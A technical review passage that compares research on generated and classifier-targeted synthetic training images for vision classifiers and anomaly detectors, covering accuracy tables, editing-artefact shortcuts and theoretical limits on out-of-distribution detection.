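| Dataset | Real images only | Plus a fixed generated set | Plus selection by classifier errors | Gain from selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 93.6% | 94.2% | 94.4% | +0.2 |
| CUB (birds) | 83.1% | 83.1% | 83.6% | +0.5 |
| Flowers | 87.4% | 89.0% | 90.0% | +1.0 |
| Birdsnap | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.6% | +0.6 |
| Food | 86.8% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 0.0 |
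| ImageNet-100 | 87.4% | 88.6% | 89.1% | +0.5 |

On average, generated images added 0.67 points and selection added another 0.47. But the system with selection also draws new images every round instead of reusing a fixed set, so some of the 0.47 may come from the greater variety of images.

Li and colleagues largely avoid this problem in another comparison, using a version that generates new images throughout training but selects them by their similarity to real ones. The full GenDataAgent beat this version on all six datasets, by 0.6 points on average. That difference includes the effect of the filter, which also uses the classifier.

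The choice of feedback signal affected accuracy about as much as using feedback at all. When the system chose photographs by the classifier's entropy instead of its probability for the correct class, average accuracy fell by 0.55 points. On Food, accuracy with entropy was 86.9%, below the 87.4% reached with the fixed set. Selecting by entropy misses images that the classifier confidently gets wrong.

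Xiang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-State-Aware Dynamic Generative Data Augmentation on Small-Scale Datasets*, varied only the feedback signal. Their system, LSADA, rotates, resizes or partly covers the main object in a photograph and generates a new background around it. Every five passes through the data, it computes a learning state for each training image:

$$L = \ell - \beta\,\frac{\ell_{\text{prev}} - \ell}{\ell_{\text{prev}}}.$$

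Here $\ell$ is the classifier's current loss on the image, $\ell_{\text{prev}}$ is the loss five passes earlier, and $\beta$ sets the weight of recent progress. $L$ is high when the classifier still gets an image wrong and is hardly improving on it. LSADA gives such images the mildest edits and easy images the strongest, which is the opposite of what an adversary would do.

On Pets, accuracy was 88.9% without feedback, 89.2% with feedback based on the classifier's predictions, and 89.7% with feedback based on the learning state. When Xiang and colleagues reversed the rule and gave the hardest images the strongest edits, accuracy fell to 88.6%, slightly below the version without feedback. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that a stronger attack on a polyp detector made worse training data. However, the differences on Pets are small, come from one dataset, and have no error bars.

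Three networks other than the classifier that guided the images reached 85.1% to 90.4% when trained on them. The feedback therefore seems to have produced generally useful images, rather than ones that only correct one network's particular errors.

### The comparisons side by side

The table below splits each gain into the two parts defined at the start. Each value is in points of the score named in the second column, so values are only roughly comparable between rows.

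| Comparison | Score | Gain without targeting | Further gain from targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Félix and colleagues, random choice and detector feedback | mAP, six datasets | +2.91 | −1.93 |
| Félix and colleagues, dataset statistics without and with feedback | mAP, six datasets | +2.37 | −1.39 |
| JTGD, without and with the hard-example loss | F1, road defects | +1.47 | +0.19 |
| Tripathi and colleagues, random and learned placement | mAP, GMU Kitchen | +2.5 | +1.0 |
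| A-Fast-RCNN, random and learned masks | mAP, VOC 2007 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| DetDiffusion, "easy" and "hard" objects | mAP, COCO | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Röhrich and colleagues, random and uncertain classes | mIoU, Cityscapes | +1.01 | +1.06 |
| Schulze and colleagues, random codes and trained generator | AUROC, ten datasets | not measured | +2 |
| Li and colleagues, fixed set and selection by errors | Accuracy, six datasets | +0.67 | +0.47 |
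| Xiang and colleagues, without and with the learning state | Accuracy, Pets | +82.1 | +0.8 |
| Blaas and colleagues, random and worst-case edits | Accuracy | +0.5 to +1.8 | about −1.5 to −3 |

The 82.1 points in the row for Xiang and colleagues reflect a very weak baseline. Their classifier started from random weights and reached only 6.8% when trained on real images alone. Ordinary random edits raised that to 48.0%.

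In the detection and segmentation rows, targeting never added more than 1.2 points. Using generated or altered images without targeting usually added more than targeting did, with learned masks as the clear exception. The gains from targeting may also be somewhat inflated, because every positive row comes from researchers who proposed the targeted method and had reason to tune it. The negative rows come from studies that compared strategies without proposing a targeted method. Röhrich and colleagues and Félix and colleagues both repeated their training runs, but they still disagree about whether targeting helps or hurts. One possible reason is that Röhrich and colleagues measured uncertainty separately for each image and preserved the difficult pixels, while Félix and colleagues used one weight per class and redrew the object itself.

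### How many images to add

The number of generated images can matter as much as which ones are chosen. In the six-dataset study, the detector did not improve steadily on any dataset as the number rose from 50 to 200. With the statistics rule, 50 images worked best on three datasets, 100 on two and 200 on one. On Road Traffic, the generated images made the detector worse at every number tested.

Dushenev, Karpov and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks*, tried a wider range of ratios of generated to real images. They adapted a diffusion model to about 50 real images of a rare class and added up to 20 times as many generated ones to a classifier's training data. The classifier was for recognising cracked magnetic tiles or a rare finding in chest X-rays, and they tested it only on real images. Each cell below gives F1 and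 then AUPRC, in percent.

| Generated images per real one | Magnetic tiles | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 / 14.1 | 19.3 / 84.6 |
| 1 | 24.2 / 26.9 | 40.7 / 84.8 |
| 4 | 29.6 / 31.3 | 68.6 / 67.7 |
| 10 | 25.1 / 30.4 | 61.5 / 73.8 |
| 20 | 23.5 / 31.1 | 53.7 / 74.1 |
| 20, without the real ones | 31.0 / 37.5 | 43.9 / 73.8 |

Among the training sets that mixed real and generated images, F1 was highest at four generated images per real one in both tasks. But for the X-rays, AUPRC was far lower at that ratio than with no generated images. Unlike AUPRC, F1 depends on a single cut-off. The generated images apparently made the classifier report findings more often but rank the images less accurately. Lowering the cut-off might have had much the same effect on F1 without generated images. On the tiles, both scores improved. The best result there came from generated images alone, even though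 Dushenev and colleagues conclude that a mixture works best.

Comparing targeted and untargeted images at a single set size can mislead, because each may work best in a different amount. Li and colleagues found that an untargeted set ten times the size of the real data did worse than one of equal size, especially on datasets with many similar classes. GenDataAgent did at least as well as the equal-sized set with only a tenth as many generated images as real ones in each round, but it replaces the generated images every round. According to the paper, a ratio of one half per round adds up to ten generated images per real one. A ratio of one tenth therefore adds up to about two per real one, or about twice as many as in the equal-sized set.

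Images that the detector gets wrong also become harder to find as training continues. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018) describes an early system that trained a classifier on generated images it had misclassified. The system beat standard augmentation, but finding new misclassified images took more computation with every round. All its training and test images were synthetic, so the improvement on real photographs is unknown.

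### Street anomalies without feedback

On real street scenes, untargeted generators have sometimes improved anomaly detectors by much more than targeting added in any of the matched comparisons. *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2024) describes POC, a system that needs no information from the anomaly detector. A segmentation model that accepts text prompts finds the road in a Cityscapes photograph, and Stable Diffusion paints an object, such as a sheep, into a random region of the road. The segmentation model then outlines the new object to create its label. If it can't find the object, the system discards the image.

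The usual alternative is to cut objects out of COCO photographs and paste them into street images. de Jorge and colleagues fine-tuned three existing anomaly detectors, Mask2Anomaly, RPL and RbA, with each kind of outlier, keeping each detector's other settings the same. The inpainted objects in the table belong to the same classes as the pasted ones, so the two columns differ mainly in how the objects were added to the image. Each cell gives AUPRC, then FPR95, in percent.

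| Test and detector | No fine-tuning | Pasted COCO objects | Inpainted objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fishyscapes Lost & Found** | | | |
| Mask2Anomaly | 36.8 / 13.9 | 64.5 / 13.1 | 73.0 / 9.2 |
| RPL | 1.6 / 66.3 | 58.4 / 3.2 | 69.2 / 1.6 |
| RbA | 61.0 / 10.6 | 70.9 / 8.7 | 78.9 / 3.3 |
| **SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track** | | | |
| Mask2Anomaly | 93.0 / 3.9 | 94.7 / 3.3 | 92.1 / 8.4 |
| RPL | 53.0 / 39.6 | 78.3 / 18.1 | 68.0 / 46.8 |
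| RbA | 86.9 / 86.4 | 91.1 / 5.4 | 89.4 / 5.0 |
| **SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track** | | | |
| Mask2Anomaly | 73.6 / 6.9 | 94.8 / 0.4 | 96.0 / 0.1 |
| RPL | 45.2 / 3.2 | 94.3 / 0.3 | 92.3 / 0.9 |
| RbA | 95.9 / 0.2 | 98.2 / 0.04 | 98.4 / 0.04 |

On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, fine-tuning on inpainted objects gave all three detectors an AUPRC 8 to 11 points higher than fine-tuning on pasted objects. On the anomaly track, pasted objects gave the higher AUPRC for all three, and RPL flagged more normal pixels after fine-tuning on inpainted objects than it did without fine-tuning.

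The list of objects mattered too. With 25 objects that someone might plausibly meet on a street, RPL's AUPRC on the anomaly track rose from 68.0% to 78.2%, level with pasting. People wrote that list without using the detector. To show that targeting helps, a targeted method would have to beat a sensible list like this one, not just a random one.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) generate the surroundings as well in *ClimaOoD*. Their system draws whole street scenes in six kinds of weather and six settings, such as tunnels and petrol stations, and then inpaints objects at sizes that suit their distance. They trained four anomaly detectors on this data, including the three that de Jorge and colleagues used, and tested them on four benchmarks of real photographs. Average precision rose in 14 of the 16 pairings of detector and benchmark. The mean gain over all 16 is 2.9 points, slightly less than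 the 3.25 that the paper reports. The largest gain was RPL's on RoadAnomaly, from 71.6% to 78.9%, while RbA fell from 98.4% to 98.0% on the obstacle track.

Some of the benefit seems to come from varied scenes. On the anomaly track, RbA scored 89.4% when trained on its original data, 90.2% with generated city streets in clear weather, and 91.3% with generated scenes in all settings and weathers. Liu and colleagues describe the three training sets as equal in size. But they list the same 89.4% elsewhere as RbA's original output, so it isn't clear whether they retrained the baseline for this comparison.

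The two papers' scores can't be compared directly. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, the RPL baseline scores 58.4% in de Jorge and colleagues' tests, with pasted COCO objects, and 70.6% in Liu and colleagues' tests. The 12.2-point gap is more than twice the 5.3 points that RPL gained from Liu and colleagues' images on this benchmark, so only comparisons within one paper can show what a generator adds. Neither paper includes a version that uses the anomaly detector's errors to choose what to generate.

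## Why can generated anomalies fail to prepare a detector for real ones?

Generated anomalies improved detectors on some street benchmarks and made them worse on others. The detector may have learned to recognise marks left by the generator, the generator may have drawn only fairly ordinary objects, or the real anomalies may have been unlike anything it could draw. These problems are easier to tell apart on a factory inspection line, where a few written rules define what is normal.

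### A worked case from factory inspection

*Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (Efe and Temizel, 2026) studies faults in which every visible part looks fine, but a part is missing, extra or wrongly combined with others. It uses photographs from MVTec LOCO, a benchmark with five products. One is a box with 15 compartments that should each hold one pushpin, and another is a juice bottle whose label must show the right fruit.

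The training uses no real faults. A person describes the correct product, and a language model, GPT-5, lists 20 ways to break the description and writes an editing instruction for each. An image editor, Gemini 3 Pro Image, then applies one instruction to each normal photograph, for example to put a second pushpin in a compartment. With the help of a vision-language model, people discard edits that don't produce a valid fault. They kept 1,463 of the 1,778 edited training images (82%).

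The classifier learns one class for each type of fault and one or more normal classes. For the juice bottles, an automatic clustering step gives each fruit its own normal class or classes. With a single normal class, the classifier might learn that cherry labels and orange juice are both normal, and miss a bottle that combines them. The anomaly score is the probability left over after adding up the normal classes $G$:

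$$s(x) = 1 - \sum_{k\in G} p_k(x).$$

If a bottle gets 0.7 for "cherry" and 0.1 for "orange", and nothing for the other normal classes, its score is 0.2.

The test set has 561 real faults and 575 normal photographs. Efe and Temizel also simulated changes in camera conditions by randomly leaving each test image unchanged, darkening it by up to 60%, or shrinking its contents by up to 15%. The table gives AUROC with and without these changes.

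| Method | Original test images | With simulated camera changes |
|---|---|---|
| Efe and Temizel, full method | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| Efe and Temizel, no brightness or zoom changes in training | 93.2% | 92.5% |
| CSAD | 97.7% | 68.1% |
| SALAD | 96.4% | 62.3% |
| LogSAD | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| PatchCore | 75.4% | 65.7% |

CSAD and SALAD also train on synthetic faults, so those faults alone don't explain the difference. But their scores depend partly on how far an image is from the normal training photographs, and darkening a photograph can increase that distance even if every part is correct. Efe and Temizel hypothesize that their classifier copes better because it learned normal and faulty products under the same lighting. The results come from a single training run.

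The classifier reached an AUROC of 100% early in training on synthetic faults made from separate validation photographs, but after training it scored 94.9% on real faults. The generated faults were therefore easier to detect than the real ones.

### Learning the edit instead of the anomaly

One possible reason is that every faulty training image had gone through the editor and no normal one had. Editing can leave traces such as a seam, a slight change in texture or mismatched lighting. A classifier can then use these traces to separate the two groups without counting pushpins. This doesn't work on real faults, because they have no such traces.

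Two features of the training make the shortcut less useful. The classifier also has to name the type of fault, which a seam doesn't reveal, and both groups of images receive random blur, noise and compression, which probably hide the fainter traces. Efe and Temizel acknowledge the risk but point out that the test images are real, so the reported score already includes any harm. They are right, but the score alone doesn't show by how many points the shortcut lowers it.

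Inpainting leaves traces that a network can learn. In *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025) replaced one object in each of 97,722 COCO photographs to create the COinCO dataset. They tested four forensic models, which locate edited regions, on 2,402 of the images without training the models on COinCO. Pixel-level average precision ranged from 50.7% to 90.3%. The best model, CAT-Net, detects irregularities in JPEG compression that people rarely notice, so an edit that looks convincing can still be easy for a network to find.

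Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios*, argue that anomaly detectors do learn such cues from pasted objects, whose lighting, size and position often don't suit the street. They retrained the RPL detector on anomalies made differently. Stable Diffusion draws objects, a second network cuts them out, and a third blends them into Cityscapes photographs, choosing their position and adjusting their size and lighting. Each cell gives AUPRC, then FPR95.

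| Real test photographs | Pasted COCO objects | Generated and COCO objects, blended |
|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 66.7% / 3.7% | 71.0% / 1.7% |
| RoadAnomaly | 67.7% / 25.7% | 67.7% / 24.8% |
| ComsAmy | 59.4% / 50.7% | 63.9% / 43.0% |

The mean AUPRC gain over the three benchmarks is 2.9 points, although the paper reports an overall gain of 6.13. Both training sets have 44,500 objects, but more than half of those in the blended set come from Stable Diffusion. The comparison changes both the objects and the blending, so the greater variety of objects could explain the whole gain. De Jorge and colleagues kept the object classes the same when they compared inpainting with pasting, and neither method was consistently better.

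An adversary can remove traces or exploit them, depending on its reward. Suppose a detector relies on seams. A generator rewarded when the detector misses its anomaly will do best by drawing one without a seam, so the detector has to learn another cue. A generator rewarded when the detector is correctly uncertain, like Lee and colleagues' GAN or the flow in NFlowJS, can gain by leaving the seam in. Rewarding misses can also fail if the generator controls fine detail, because it can lower the anomaly score with a faint pattern, as a pixel-level attack does. These effects follow from the objectives, but their strength in practice is unclear.

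To test how much a detector relies on editing traces, researchers could edit some normal regions with the same tool and still label them "normal". In MVTec LOCO's breakfast boxes, two oranges and a peach may lie in any order, so the tool could swap the peach with an orange without creating a fault. On a street, it could replace one car with another. Researchers would then train one detector with these extra images and a second with the same number of unedited normal images, and compare the two on real anomalies. If the first detector does better, the second was probably relying on traces.

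This control can still fail if the training set contains unedited normal regions but no unedited anomalies, because the detector can learn that anything without editing traces is normal. A detector that followed this rule would miss every real anomaly. Computing the anomaly loss only on edited regions, both normal and anomalous, would remove the incentive to learn it.

Tripathi and colleagues used an early form of this control for object detectors, blending in patches of background, but neither Xia and colleagues nor Efe and Temizel ran the control. COinCO nearly provides one, because the same tool drew both the objects that suit their scene and those that don't. Yang and colleagues trained small vision-language models on equal numbers of each to judge whether an object's size, location and neighbours make sense. This training raised average accuracy on 2,000 unedited photographs from 63.1%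 to 87.2%.

They conclude that the models learned context and not inpainting artefacts. The balanced training set is better evidence for this than the test on unedited photographs. Every object in those photographs counted as suitable, so a model that always answered "suitable" would have scored 100%.

### Realism against rarity

A newer image generator may leave fewer traces, but it may also be worse at drawing anomalies. Yang and colleagues made COinCO with Stable Diffusion, requesting an object from a random one of COCO's 80 classes each time. Three large vision-language models agreed on whether the object suited its scene in 73,929 images, and they classified it as out of place in 88% of those. According to Yang and colleagues, the stronger models Flux and Qwen Image focus on the visual quality of objects that suit the scene and tend to lose the ability to draw objects that don't. They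 also keep less precisely to the requested region. The main paper gives no failure rates, so the size of the effect is unclear.

A simplified calculation shows why it might happen. Given the surroundings $r$ and a prompt $c$, an inpainting model draws an image $x$ with a probability roughly proportional to

$$p(x\mid r)\;p(c\mid x).$$

The chance that the model draws an image is proportional to how plausible the image is in those surroundings multiplied by how well it matches the prompt. Suppose the prompt is "sofa" and the model can draw only a sofa or a car on the road. The car has a plausibility of 0.01 and matches the prompt with probability 0.00001, which gives 0.0000001. The sofa has a plausibility of 0.000001 and matches with probability 0.9, which gives 0.0000009, so the model draws a sofa 90% of the time. If a newer model has learned to treat sofas on roads as 100 times less plausible,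 it draws a sofa only about 8% of the time. Giving the prompt more weight makes sofas more likely again, but too much weight tends to make pictures look artificial.

A realism constraint learned from ordinary streets causes the same conflict during adversarial training. A discriminator trained only on normal street photographs may give a sofa a low score however well the generator draws it, so the generator can more easily get a high score by drawing an odd-looking car.

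Automatic checks can remove more of the unusual cases. Yang and colleagues kept an image only if a detector, YOLOv8x, found the requested object within three rounds of inpainting. In a separate check against human labels, the detector found only 67.9% of the objects that people had confirmed were present. This filter, like ReCon's, therefore discards many objects that are hard to detect.

In Efe and Temizel's study, 9 of the 100 planned fault types had too few valid images to form a class. Two of these put a pushpin in an unusual position, either resting on a dividing wall or inside the box but outside every compartment. Colour changes, such as a red pushpin, produced enough valid images. The paper doesn't explain the failures, but at least one may have come from the language model's instruction, which was to move the pushpin outside the box altogether.

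The best available remedy is to require that an object look realistic, but not that it belong in the scene. Xia and colleagues' system comes close to this. It uses Stable Diffusion to generate an object in a plausible setting, such as a dog in the wild, and then moves the object to a street, so the image generator never has to draw an implausible scene. However, cutting out the dog and blending its edges into the street can leave new traces, which makes the control with edited normal regions more important.

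### Anomalies the generator never makes

Every generated fault in Efe and Temizel's training set breaks a rule that someone wrote down, so the set would have gaps even if the image editor were perfect. They did not separately test real faults of types missing from their list, and they left scratches and other structural damage out of the test. GPT-5's training data may also have included descriptions of the benchmark's faults, since MVTec LOCO has been public since 2022. Training the classifier without a few fault types and then testing it on real faults of those types would show how well it detects unfamiliar ones.

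Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any method could cope with all surprises. In their setting, an algorithm $A$ receives a training set $S$ of $n$ normal examples and no outliers. At test time, it faces a mixture of normal inputs and outliers, and its risk $R$ is the average loss over that mixture. Detection is learnable if

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h\in H} R_D(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n),\qquad \epsilon(n)\to 0,$$

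for every allowed combination $D$ of normal data and outliers. $H$ is the set of detectors that the chosen model can represent. In plain terms, one algorithm must approach the best possible detector as the normal data grow, whichever allowed outliers turn up.

If every combination is allowed, no algorithm can do this. Fang, Li and colleagues also prove that, even if no input can be both normal and an outlier, detection is not learnable for standard neural networks when there are infinitely many possible inputs.

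Suppose a detector is trained on 10,000 street photographs, and none shows a rickshaw. Rickshaws might be a rare but normal vehicle in that city, or they might be something the detector should flag. The training photographs could be the same in both cases, so the algorithm would produce the same detector, and it would be wrong about rickshaws in one case. More photographs might settle the question for rickshaws, but there could always be a rarer object that poses the same problem.

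Detection becomes learnable under stronger assumptions. With a suitable model and a bounded range of inputs, every outlier need only lie more than some fixed distance $\tau$ from the normal data. Fang, Li and colleagues associate this condition with images that differ from the normal ones in both content and style. Outliers that resemble normal data may overlap with it, and detection may then not be learnable. The researchers leave a full theory of this case open. Their longer paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the analysis to AUROC and again concludes that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

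Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, allow any detector and let the amount of data needed vary from case to case. Even then, ruling out overlap between normal inputs and outliers doesn't guarantee that detection is learnable. If outliers are more than $\tau$ away from normal inputs, though, a detector can succeed by accepting every input within $\tau$ of a training example and flagging the rest. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is learnable without this gap if the two groups don't overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density.

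The impossibility results also apply to methods that train on synthetic outliers. A method like NFlowJS, which generates its own outliers, is still an algorithm that starts from normal data, and adding a pretrained diffusion model doesn't change that. No generator can therefore guarantee a detector that works for every possible anomaly.

But the theorems concern the worst case over all allowed combinations. They don't imply that training on synthetic outliers is useless for detecting the sofas, animals and lost cargo that a car might meet, and they don't show which generator is best or how many images it should make.

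### How far the training outliers reach

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive a bound that is closer to practice. For a detector with learned parameters $\hat w$, the risk on normal data and real outliers satisfies, with high probability and under certain assumptions,

$$R(\hat w) \le \min_w\big(R_{\text{normal}}(w)+\alpha R_{\text{train}}(w)\big) + \alpha L\,W(D_{\text{real}},D_{\text{train}}) + \text{sampling error}.$$

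$R_{\text{train}}$ is the risk on the training outliers, $\alpha$ is the weight given to outliers, and $L$ limits how quickly the loss can change from one input to another. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the training outliers would have to move to match the real ones. Adding more training images of the same kind reduces the sampling error but not $W$. A large $W$ weakens the guarantee but doesn't prove that the detector will fail.

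An adversary can reduce the distance between the training outliers and the real ones. Wang, Fang and colleagues search for the outliers with the highest loss within a radius $\rho$ of the training outliers. If the real outliers are 10 away from the training outliers and $\rho$ is 2, the nearest outliers in the enlarged set are at most 8 away from the real ones. On the CIFAR benchmarks, this search lowered average FPR95 by 2.0 to 13.5 points compared with ordinary outlier exposure. The adversary can reduce the distance only by the radius of its search, and too large a radius could take in normal images.

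In *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023) also optimise new outliers beyond those they were given, because they doubt that any collection of outliers covers the whole boundary. The other remedy is to start with more varied outliers. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) proves that more diverse outliers lower an upper bound on the detector's error, but notes that collecting them is expensive. Generating them should be cheaper.

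Xia and colleagues' results support adding more objects. With their full method, which also includes a new loss and anomaly score, raising the number of objects from 11,125 to 44,500 increased AUPRC by 4.9 points on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, 8.5 on RoadAnomaly and 3.8 on ComsAmy.

Adding objects to training images doesn't close every gap between those images and real scenes. ComsAmy consists of 468 photographs from the web, 218 of them taken in bad weather or at night. The original RPL detector had an AUPRC of 65.4% in clear weather and 49.7% in adverse conditions. With Xia and colleagues' full method, the scores rose to 72.5% and 54.7%, but the gap between them widened from 15.7 to 17.8 points. The method placed its new objects in Cityscapes photographs, which don't show blizzards or sandstorms.

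Unrelated outliers can also make a model worse at recognising known objects in unusual forms. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compares two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, one with outlier exposure. The outliers improved detection on most benchmarks with new classes, but not on the handwritten digits of MNIST, probably because digits look so different from photographs. Outlier exposure also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes whose appearance had changed.

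Efe and Temizel's classifier, by contrast, remained accurate when the images became darker or smaller. Its synthetic faults were made by editing the normal photographs, so the classifier could not use lighting or camera position to tell the faulty images from the normal ones. Outliers from another dataset may differ from the normal images in many such ways. The two studies use different models and tests, but the difference in their results is a reason to make anomalies by editing normal scenes.
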